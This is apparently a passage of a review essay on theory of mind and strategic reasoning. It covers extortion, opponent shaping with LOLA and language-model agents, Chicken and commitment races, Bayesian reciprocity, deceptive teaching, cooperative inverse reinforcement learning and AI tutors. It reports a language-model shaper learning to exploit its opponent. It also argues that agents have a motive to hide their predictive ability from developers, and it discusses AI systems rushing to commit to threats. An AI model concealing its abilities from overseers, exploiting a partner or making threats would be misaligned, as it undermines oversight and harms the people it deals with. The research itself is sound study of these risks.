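This is a good argument that extortion need not win in the long run, but it assumes that players of the same kind meet and copy one another. Hilbe and colleagues found that when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, extorters never have to face other extorters, and the population that adapts more slowly can extort the other. In one simulation, the slower side received more than 90% of the gains from cooperation on average. In this model, a company whose negotiating software stays the same for years while its customers adjust to each new offer would be in the stronger position.

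### Shaping how an opponent learns

The extorter benefits from the victim's learning, but her strategy comes from a mathematical proof. Opponent shaping means building agents that find such strategies themselves, by accounting for how their behaviour will change what others learn.

The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed for agents that learn by small steps. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary, or "naive", learner changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$ and treats the other agent as if it would never change. A LOLA agent instead asks what its reward will be after the other agent has taken its own next learning step:

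$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \; + \; \delta\eta \, \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first term is the naive learner's step, of size $\delta$. The second term shapes the other agent's learning, and $\eta$ is the size of the other agent's step. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's strategy. The last factor measures how agent 1's strategy affects what agent 2 gains from that change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that becomes more willing to return cooperation makes cooperating more rewarding for the other agent. The other agent then learns to cooperate more, which benefits the first.

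Foerster and colleagues tried this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and mostly learned to defect. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat in 81% of 50 runs. When one LOLA agent played one naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The LOLA agent did better than its opponent, but the naive learner also did better than the −1.99 it got against another naive learner.

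Two LOLA agents did better still, at −1.04 each. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA and tried to look one step further ahead gained nothing by doing so. But Foerster and colleagues tested only opponents that learn by small steps of this kind, and they expected that someone could find other ways to exploit a LOLA agent. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

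The basic version also requires direct access to the opponent's strategy, which an agent usually doesn't have. Foerster and colleagues had agents estimate the strategy from observed moves instead, and tested this in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took every coin they could. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's strategies, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. In this game, agents with less accurate models of each other cooperated less.

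Later methods looked further ahead and were better at exploitation. In 2022 Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping, in which an agent plays many episodes against an opponent that learns between them, and tries to maximise its own total reward across all the episodes. Against naive learners, their agent discovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. When two such agents faced each other, they learned to cooperate.

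*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, played five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the ordinary learner, had its weights updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, was updated only after all five, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its moves on what its opponent learned. The only information the shaper received about the game's history was the result of the last round and a running count of earlier results.

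| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The opponent's payoff of 0.10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is lower than any that Press and Dyson's victim would accept. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by defecting in every round, but it did not learn to do so. During training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally let it fall slowly towards zero.

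In Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by letting the other down, the same method helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of runs had ended with both hunting hares. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation paid it best. The shaper then cooperated with its opponent instead of exploiting it, and the opponent got 2.86 instead of 1, even though its own payoffs had not changed.

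A further test suggests that understanding alone is not enough to exploit an opponent. An ordinary learner that received a summary of all the moves in the current episode still could not shape its opponent. It also needed an incentive to account for how the opponent would change. All of these results come from one small model choosing between two moves, without any conversation. The method also works only if the victim keeps learning from the encounter. Garcia Segura and colleagues mention that this could become a practical problem with agents that train on data from their own interactions.

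### When a good predictor does worse

So far, the player with the better model has come out ahead. In the game of Chicken, the better model can be a handicap. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

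If neither driver knows anything about the other, they might each go straight half the time. This is an equilibrium because swerving and going straight then give each driver the same average payoff, 0.75.

Now suppose the first driver can predict perfectly what the second will do, and the second driver knows this. She throws her steering wheel out of the window, and he predicts that she will go straight. He can swerve and get 0.5 or crash and get 0, so he swerves. She gets 1.5, and his ability to predict her has lowered his score from 0.75 to 0.5.

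The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Let $a$ be the probability that he predicts her correctly, and assume that he always responds in the best way to what he expects. She then gets

$$\text{from going straight: } 1.5a \qquad \text{from swerving: } 0.5a + (1-a) = 1 - 0.5a$$

Going straight is better for her whenever $a$ is above 1/2. So if others know that someone predicts better than a coin toss, they have a reason to go straight.

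But the harm comes from her knowing about his ability. Once the steering wheel is gone, he is better off for having noticed. If he could keep his ability secret while she went on choosing at random, he would swerve when she went straight and go straight when she swerved, for an average of $(0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1$. The ability is therefore worth 1 to him if it is secret and 0.5 if it is public, compared with 0.75 if he doesn't have it. This gives agents a motive to hide how well they understand others, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that developers and their systems will be open about this ability.

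When language models played Chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent, which kept adjusting to the shaper's play, learned to give way. The side that did not adjust got more, as in the case of the slowly evolving population of extorters.

### Commitment races

If the first side to commit wins, each side wants to commit first. Clifton calls this a commitment race and worries that powerful AI systems, or the people in charge of them, may rush to commit to carrying out threats if others don't meet their demands. Learning about the other side can be a disadvantage in such a race. A driver who sees that the other has thrown out his steering wheel has little choice but to swerve. He may therefore prefer to throw out his own first, without looking, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

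The risk of a crash puts some limit on the race to commit. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of drivers commit without looking, while the rest wait, give way to anyone who has committed, and swerve when they meet each other. A driver who commits gets 1.5 from those who wait and 0 from those who have also committed, or $1.5(1-q)$ on average. A driver who waits gets $1 - 0.5q$ on average, so committing is better only while $q$ is below 1/2. Choosing whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, played one step earlier, and if half the drivers commit, a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. With the payoffs in Clifton's version, where a driver loses 1 by giving way and 10 in a crash, one driver in ten would commit and one meeting in a hundred would end in a crash, so crashes become rarer as they become more harmful.

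Another reply is that the predictor should deter this by announcing in advance that he will go straight against anyone who throws out a steering wheel to make him swerve. If the other driver believes him, committing will get her 0 instead of 1.5, so she does better to keep her wheel and swerve. Like refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game, this works only if the other player learns of the policy before she commits. If she has already committed, or has deliberately avoided finding out, his policy leads to a crash. Two drivers might also each think the other was the first to commit.

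Software may offer a better version of this. If two programs can read each other's code, one could follow the rule "swerve if the other program has this same rule, and otherwise go straight". Two copies of that program would both swerve and get 1 each, and neither would gain by switching to a more aggressive program. Game theorists call this program equilibrium, and Clifton's agenda lists research on it among the tools for making commitments credible. But the other side has to be able to check that the code it reads is the code that will run, and if two developers write slightly different peaceful rules, their programs might not recognise each other as peaceful.

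Greater openness could help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country that watches another closely is likely to notice if the other starts building a doomsday device, and could object before the device is finished. But openness also gives a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen.

Human societies deal with some of this through law. Contracts let people commit to deliver goods or repay a loan, but a blackmailer usually can't ask a court to jail him if he fails to carry out his threat. Clifton asks how much worse things would be if people could commit to anything, and whether the law ever allowed commitments that it now forbids.

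## How understanding a partner makes coordination and reciprocity possible

The reply to the warning depends on the claim that agents need reasonably accurate beliefs about one another to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, which only copies the other player's last move, looks like a counterexample, because two players who follow it cooperate as long as neither makes a mistake.

### When a mistake looks like a betrayal

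Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Press and Dyson's (3, 1, 5 and 0). In round 10 Bob defects by mistake. In round 11 Alice copies his defection, while Bob copies her cooperation. In round 12 they swap moves, and they keep taking turns punishing each other until someone makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting.

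In a long enough game, all four combinations of moves come up equally often, so each player averages $(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25$, the same as if both players chose each move by coin toss. This average is the same however rare the mistakes are.

Better rules can repair some of the damage. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a move that scored well and changes one that didn't. If Alice and Bob both use it and Bob defects by mistake, Alice switches to defection, while Bob, who has just scored 5, defects again. Both now score only 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. But against someone who always defects, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every second round. A fixed rule responds only to the move, so it has to be as forgiving towards a partner who defects deliberately as towards one who defects by mistake.

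### Inferring why a partner refused

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), designed an agent that responds to the likely motive. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij} \, R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is another player's payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability that player $j$ values others by this same formula. The agent therefore values others' payoffs to the extent that it believes they value its payoff in the same way.

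In the paper's simplest game, a player can give, which lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or keep, which changes neither. Bob gives if $-1 + 3B > 0$, where $B$ is the probability he assigns to Alice being a reciprocator like him, so he gives when $B$ is above 1/3. He starts with $B = 0.5$ and divides the remaining probability equally between two other types, a selfish player who values only her own payoff and an altruist who values everyone's equally. Suppose one move in ten is a mistake. The table shows what Bob should believe after Alice keeps, depending on what he did before.

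| Alice is | At first | She keeps, unprovoked | She keeps after Bob kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| selfish | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| an altruist | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If Alice keeps without provocation, she is probably selfish, so Bob stops giving. But if Bob accidentally kept first, a reciprocating Alice would put the chance that he is a reciprocator at only 0.17, so she would keep too. If she does, Bob becomes more confident that she is a reciprocator.

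Bob therefore gives on his next turn, which brings Alice's belief about him back up to 0.5, and she gives again. Two tit-for-tat players would still be punishing each other. Bob can only work this out by considering what Alice believes about him, which is second-order theory of mind. Without it, he could not tell whether a refusal was justified or selfish.

Forgiveness also depends on the partners' history. If Bob is 98% sure of Alice after a long friendship, with the other 2% split evenly, an unprovoked refusal lowers his confidence only to about 91%, and he keeps giving.

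Working out nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob believes, usually takes a lot of computation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid most of it by having each agent calculate what an outsider would believe after seeing everything that both players saw. Alice and Bob can then use the same calculation for each other's beliefs. The method assumes that they saw the same things.

### How the reciprocator did against its rivals

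Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the agent in games that never repeat exactly. One player chooses among randomly generated ways of helping others, and what the player gives up and what the others gain vary each time. Tit-for-tat can't play these games because the options aren't labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In simulated populations of ten, players occasionally copied more successful ones, and reciprocators became the most common type once each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, reciprocators beat selfish players at error rates of up to about 30%.

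The agent could also cooperate with players it would never meet again, provided it had seen how they treated others. This cooperation survived error rates of over 20% in players' actions. Errors in their observations were much more harmful, and selfish players took over once the rate of these errors reached 7.5%. When two players have seen different things but each thinks they saw the same, their models of each other's beliefs are wrong.

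In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the reciprocator's rivals included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortionate strategy, and players who always cooperated or always defected. Cooperation broke down above a 10% error rate without the reciprocator, but survived at two to three times that rate with it. It also survived in shorter games and when cooperating brought smaller benefits.

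This is the best evidence here for the reply, but the simulations favoured the reciprocator in at least two ways. Its initial beliefs covered every type of player in the tournament, so it never met a strategy it hadn't considered. The selfish players looked only at the payoff of their current choice, so they never behaved well for a while to win trust. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but a patient cheat could adopt it until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

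The agent cooperates because it values others' payoffs as well as modeling their minds, but it does not value everyone's payoff. If Bob becomes sure that Alice is an altruist who will give no matter what he does, his estimate of the probability that she is a reciprocator approaches zero, and he stops caring about her payoff. He can use the same inference to recognise a partner and to identify agents he can take from without consequences. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which warns about this kind of dual use, helped fund the research.

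### People who are good at reading others

If theory of mind helps people cooperate, it should help most when their best choice depends on predicting what the other person will do. *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (Ridinger and McBride, 2017) tested this with students who played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, for real money. Each player got $6 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $8 and the other got $1. The students also took a standard test of theory of mind, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling.

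When 112 students chose at the same time, those with high scores cooperated about as often as those with low scores. This is unsurprising, since anyone who cares only about the money should defect whatever the other player does.

Another 104 students played a version in which one player moved first and the other could respond. If the second player returns cooperation with probability $q$ and always answers defection with defection, the first player can expect $6q + (1-q)$ from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 0.4. In earlier experiments, 30 to 50% of second players reciprocated, so an accurate estimate of $q$ could easily change the first player's decision.

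In Ridinger and McBride's experiment, first players cooperated about 3 percentage points more for each extra correct answer on the eye test, though this result was statistically weak. Second players with higher scores were also more likely to return cooperation. The link with test scores largely disappeared after accounting for what students expected others to do. Ridinger and McBride concluded that people who read others well were no kinder by nature, but cooperated more because they had better beliefs about others.

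In a third experiment, 68 students decided whether to cooperate with each of the 36 pairs of eyes. Students with high scores cooperated more with eyes that looked trustworthy and less with eyes that didn't. However, the "partner's" response was whatever most of another group had guessed a person with those eyes would do. The experiment therefore rewarded students for sharing that group's impressions, which might be wrong about the person.

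It is unclear whether the result holds more widely. *It Is Not All About You* (Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 study in which people who scored higher on the same eye test cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It also cites criticism that the test mostly measures how well people recognise emotions.

In their own experiment, players had no reason to cheat. The researchers randomly paired 350 young adults to solve puzzles over a voice call. One player saw four unfamiliar symbols and had to describe them. The other had to search six columns of eight symbols for the one that contained all four, then say in what order to click them. The researchers measured theory of mind separately, with questions about characters in a film.

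Pairs in which both players scored high on this test made errors in 9.8% of rounds, compared with 14.0% for pairs in which both scored low. Each partner's score independently predicted errors. Pairs were assigned at random, so the partner's effect can't simply be due to perceptive people choosing each other. But the two scores together explained only 5.4% of the variation in errors, and they did not predict how many puzzles a pair solved, since a pair could also fail by running out of time.

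The players probably coordinated largely through conversation. In one round a player describes a symbol as "not dissimilar to a euro sign", and in another it is "that euro sign from before". Once the pair had a name for it, neither had to work out what the other meant. So theory of mind may matter most at the start of such a task and when an agreed name turns out to be ambiguous.

*A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021) found that people are better at using theory of mind with others than against them. In its game, 120 four-year-olds hid stickers under one of two cups and then pointed to a cup when an experimenter asked where the stickers were. The experimenter always believed them. Misleading her won a sticker for the child in the competitive version, and one each for the child and the experimenter in the cooperative version.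 The younger four-year-olds did better in the cooperative version, and the older ones did equally well in both.

Adults who played online also did better when the other player shared the prize, winning 71% of rounds instead of 51% in one study and 81% instead of 66% in another. But the lower scores when competing may come from trying to be unpredictable rather than from weaker theory of mind. Being unpredictable makes sense against a real competitor, who would expect a lie, but someone who points at random wins only half the time against a player who believes everything. The adults did change their answers more often when competing. People won by creating a false belief in both the cooperative and competitive versions, so the results show that deception can serve a shared goal but are less informative about honest cooperation.

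### When thinking further ahead ends cooperation

Theory of mind can also destroy cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will play exactly three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The table applies level-*k* reasoning to this game, starting with a level-0 player who cooperates until the other defects and then always defects.

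| Level | Plan | Total against the level below | Total if both players do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate unless the other has defected | | 9 |
| 1 | As level 0, but defect in round 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | Cooperate in round 1, then defect | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Defect from the start | 7 | 3 |

At level 1, Alice notices that nobody can punish her after round 3, so she defects in it. At level 2, she realises that Bob has noticed this too and will defect in round 3 whatever she does, so she has nothing to lose by defecting in round 2. At level 3, she expects him to defect in round 2 for the same reason, so she sees no point in cooperating in round 1.

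At every step, a player who thinks one level further than the other gains 2 points, but if both think one level further, each loses 2. Two players at level 3 end up with a third of what two players at the simplest level get. The same argument applies to a game of a hundred rounds, but it takes more steps.

Alice has to be quite sure how Bob thinks for this to work. Suppose she believes that he is a level-0 player with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects. If she cooperates in round 1, continues only if he does too, and defects in round 3, she gets 11 from the first kind of Bob and 2 from the second. If she defects throughout, she gets 7 and 3. Cooperating is better if

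$$11p + 2(1-p) > 7p + 3(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above 1/5. So even a modest chance that Bob is a simple cooperator can save the first two rounds. Better theory of mind helps if it reveals that he is one, and hurts if it reveals that he is calculating the end of the game. An unknown number of rounds also removes the problem, because no round is then certain to be the last.

The experiments on quick decisions that Dafoe and colleagues cited are much weaker evidence that thinking makes people selfish. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017. Counting everyone assigned to either group, the hurried group gave 0.4 percentage points less than the group that had to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original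 data.

About two thirds of the people told to hurry missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 points more. But the groups were then no longer random, since people who decide quickly may be more generous to begin with. The replication therefore gives little reason to think time pressure itself makes people cooperate.

### Where conventions and simple rules are enough

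Theory of mind adds little to performance on some shared tasks. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each person played with and without a module that inferred the human's habits and plans and adjusted the agent's behaviour to fit. The module made no significant difference to the team's score, though people felt that the agent understood them better. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower than the others, and most participants considered messages an extra burden.

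The design helps explain this. Both players could see the whole kitchen, every order and everything the other was carrying. Even without the module, the agent followed a rule to start with the most urgent order. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the module's output, it concluded that the human also dealt with urgent orders first and advised the agent to do the same. The inference may have been accurate, but the agent was already following that rule. The module also updated its conclusions only every 75 steps of a 500-step game. More frequent updates, or a task with more hidden information, might have produced a different result.

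The kitchen was a ring with narrow aisles, so the players could block each other. If both always walk clockwise, they never meet head-on, and neither needs to guess where the other is going. A convention can even help strangers who never agreed on it. Markiewicz and colleagues mention an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without communicating. Many people choose Grand Central station at noon. Choosing it takes some thought about what the other person will find obvious, but no knowledge of that particular person.

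A different cooking game shows when it helps to know the individual partner. Hypothetical Minds, the GPT-4 agent from 2024 that wrote down and checked guesses about other players, was tested in a divided kitchen with one cook on each side. One side was nearer the tomatoes and the other nearer the serving counter, so the cooks did best by dividing up the work. Cross and colleagues found that the agent outscored its rivals with every partner, but by more when the partner was useful. When the partner did nothing, simpler language-model agents did fairly well by repeating the steps for making soup. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alongside copies of itself did moderately well with a skilled partner but very badly with an unhelpful one, because it had learned to rely on the other cook doing half the work.

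The same agent had less of an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It got the best score in five of ten scenarios, but a reinforcement-learning method scored higher overall. In some of those five, the partner defected at first but would cooperate if punished, and the agent defected until the partner changed, then cooperated. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can earn high rewards in this game without identifying the partner's strategy. Their agent also wasted time walking across the map to collect resources, so its score partly reflects poor navigation.

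Cooperation doesn't always need a model of the other agent. A convention is enough when everyone shares it and the situation is familiar. A fixed rule can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with few mistakes, and an agent that has learned by trial and error can work with the kind of partner it trained with. Explicit models of beliefs and motives are most useful when the partner is unfamiliar, the options keep changing, or a refusal could be a mistake, a punishment or selfishness. A household robot would face all of these on its first day. After a month with the same family, it could probably do much of its work from habit, until someone did something unexpected.

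## How a teacher uses a model of the learner

A family with a new household robot also has to teach it things, such as which cupboard the glasses go in and which rug to stay off. According to the reply to the warning, teaching, like coordination, requires reasonably accurate beliefs about the other mind. This is plausible, since a teacher who can predict what a pupil will conclude from an example can pick a better one. But someone who wants to mislead the pupil can use the same prediction.

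### Choosing an example

Bayesian teaching is a mathematical model of this choice. Its standard form comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis $h$ and picks example $e$ with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid e)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid e)$ is how strongly the learner would believe $h$ after seeing $e$, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the most convincing example. As Ho, Littman and colleagues explain in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), a teacher with $\alpha = 0$ picks at random, and one with a very large $\alpha$ always picks the most convincing example. When $\alpha = 1$, the teacher picks each example in proportion to how convincing it would be.

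Suppose a pupil is learning a rule about the numbers from 1 to 20. He thinks it is either "even numbers", which covers ten numbers, or "multiples of 4", which covers five, and he considers the two equally likely. He also assumes that his examples come at random from the correct set. The correct rule is "even numbers".

| Example | Its probability if the rule is "even" | Its probability if the rule is "multiples of 4" | Pupil's belief in "even" afterwards |
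|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The numbers 2, 10, 14 and 18 work as well as 6, and the other multiples of 4 work as badly as 4. A teacher who picked even numbers at random would show him a helpful number half the time. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ does so 75% of the time, and one with $\alpha = 2$ does so 90%.

A pupil who knows that his teacher chooses this way can draw stronger conclusions. With $\alpha = 1$, a teacher of "even numbers" would show 4 only 5% of the time, while a teacher of "multiples of 4" would show it 20% of the time. If the pupil sees 4, he should assign "multiples of 4" a probability of $0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8$, rather than 2/3. This takes second-order theory of mind, because he must consider what the teacher expects him to believe.

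Real teachers seem to choose their examples carefully. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught patterns in strings of characters by showing some strings that fitted the pattern and some that didn't. Their examples formed clusters, very unlike a random sample, that can make learning much easier.

A good teacher can also save the learner a lot of searching. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that even a learner who chooses his own questions has to search for the boundary of a concept, while a teacher can guide him to it. If the rule is "numbers up to 387" and the range goes up to 1,000, a learner who keeps halving the range needs about ten questions, but a teacher needs only two examples: 387 belongs and 388 does not.

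### Misleading with true examples

Now suppose the teacher wants the pupil to believe that the rule is "multiples of 4". She shows him 4, which also fits the true rule, "even numbers", and the probability he gives the false rule rises to two thirds. Each further multiple of 4 doubles the odds, so after 4, 8 and 12 the probability is 8/9. She uses the same model of him as the honest teacher and only puts a different hypothesis into the formula.

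A pupil who trusts his teacher to choose helpful examples is easier to mislead. Each multiple of 4 raises his odds by a factor of four, so after three examples he is more than 98% sure.

Someone can deceive another person without saying anything untrue by choosing what evidence they see. A man selling a house with a leaking roof could invite the buyer to look at the loft three times, always on a dry day. She sees a dry loft each time and becomes more confident that the roof is sound, because she treats his choice of days as random. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* applies the mathematics of teaching to attackers who choose training examples to mislead a machine-learning system.

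A teacher who gives only true examples can mislead this pupil only by making the rule look narrower than it is. If the rule were "multiples of 4", she could not convince him that it was "even numbers", because every multiple of 4 she showed him would make him more confident of the truth. A ban on false statements would therefore stop some of this deception, but not all of it.

### When a person teaches a machine

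Inverse planning usually assumes that people pursue their goals efficiently, but a robot's owner who knows that it is learning from her has a reason to act differently, as a teacher would. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at first what produces it. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching the robot, and no separate reward for teaching is needed. The robot should help her get what she wants without coming to want it for itself. For example, if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should try to get her some.

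In their example, a woman makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts by treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It assumes she will simply make what she likes best. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples.

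| She makes | Worth to her now | Robot's estimate of $\theta$ | Robot makes | Worth to her later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she makes two staples, the robot correctly infers that she prefers them, but greatly overestimates how much. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later. The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she considered only the two items she makes herself, she would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

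Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned where the rewards were on a map. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, the robot did better with instructive demonstrations, though the "human" giving them was also a program. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve such games and removed the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. This let them test larger problems, in which the simulated human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she earned more reward.

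Ho and colleagues had sixty online participants walk across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points a step. One group earned points only for their own walk. The other group also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, and they more often stepped on several safe colours or walked in loops over them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that a learning algorithm estimated the rewards better from demonstrations meant to show something than from those that were not.

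### When the machine misjudges its teacher

These benefits depend on whether the robot knows when someone is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a woman to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, she is as likely to take the pavement as the grass when she isn't trying to teach, but when she is teaching, she will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed.

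Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then observes her take the pavement. A "literal" robot, which assumes that she isn't teaching, raises the probability to 2/3. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that she is, raises it to 1. If she was just walking home, the pedagogic robot has drawn a conclusion she never meant to suggest, and because it is certain, it has no reason to check.

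Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot have the same payoff, a literal robot with a person who teaches does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who doesn't. The teaching is designed to help a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as without one. When the person isn't teaching, the literal robot's assumption is correct, so no other robot can do better. The proof assumes that people who try to teach don't make the outcome worse.

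With the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason was that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the mathematical model of a teacher better than the model of someone who just walks to the goal. In simulations, this variation reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, but it did not explain the whole result.

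Milli and Dragan show that giving a robot a model that predicts people better can make its inferences about their goals worse. Suppose the robot is trying to tell which of two goals a person has. If people take some action only when they have the first goal, seeing it reveals the goal, however often they take it. For ambiguous actions, which people take with either goal, the robot needs to know how often people with each goal take them. A model can be very accurate about the revealing actions and wrong about the ambiguous ones. In Milli and Dragan's example, which has nine observations, one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does, yet assigns a lower probability to the correct goals (0.125 compared with 0.148).

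### What language model tutors have achieved

Language models should be able to learn about a student from conversation, but few studies have tested whether this helps anyone learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language model tutors. Only 20 explicitly modeled what the student knew, and 14 used that model to decide what to do next. Ten measured human learning, and just one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the others were never meant to measure learning, so the low numbers show a gap in the evidence rather than failures.

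*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a learner model helps. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course with the same lessons and chatbot. Half did practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the rest, a program estimated each student's starting level, highest attainable level and speed of learning, and updated these estimates from the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and used the best sequence to choose the next problem.

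The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam without devices. Those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already had programming skills gained almost nothing.

Both groups did the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to students spending more time and making more attempts. The personalised group also had harder problems on average. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the result, but their argument depends on a pilot study with only 28 students. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, adds that the students were volunteers, many highly motivated, so it is unclear whether the system would help students who have fallen behind.

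The Taipei program estimated how much students knew. A good human tutor also tries to work out what a student has misunderstood, and *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested whether this helps. The researchers had 400 adults practise writing equations for fences and gave each one of four kinds of feedback: the right answer, a general explanation, that explanation plus an AI's account of the person's own mistake, or a conversation in which the AI asked guiding questions.

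The account of the person's own mistake had no detectable benefit over the general explanation, perhaps because people who got both had already read what they needed. People who had the conversations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the skills they had practised than people in the two explanation groups, though this difference was only just statistically significant. They did no better on other questions. Their practice also took 13 minutes instead of about 7, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

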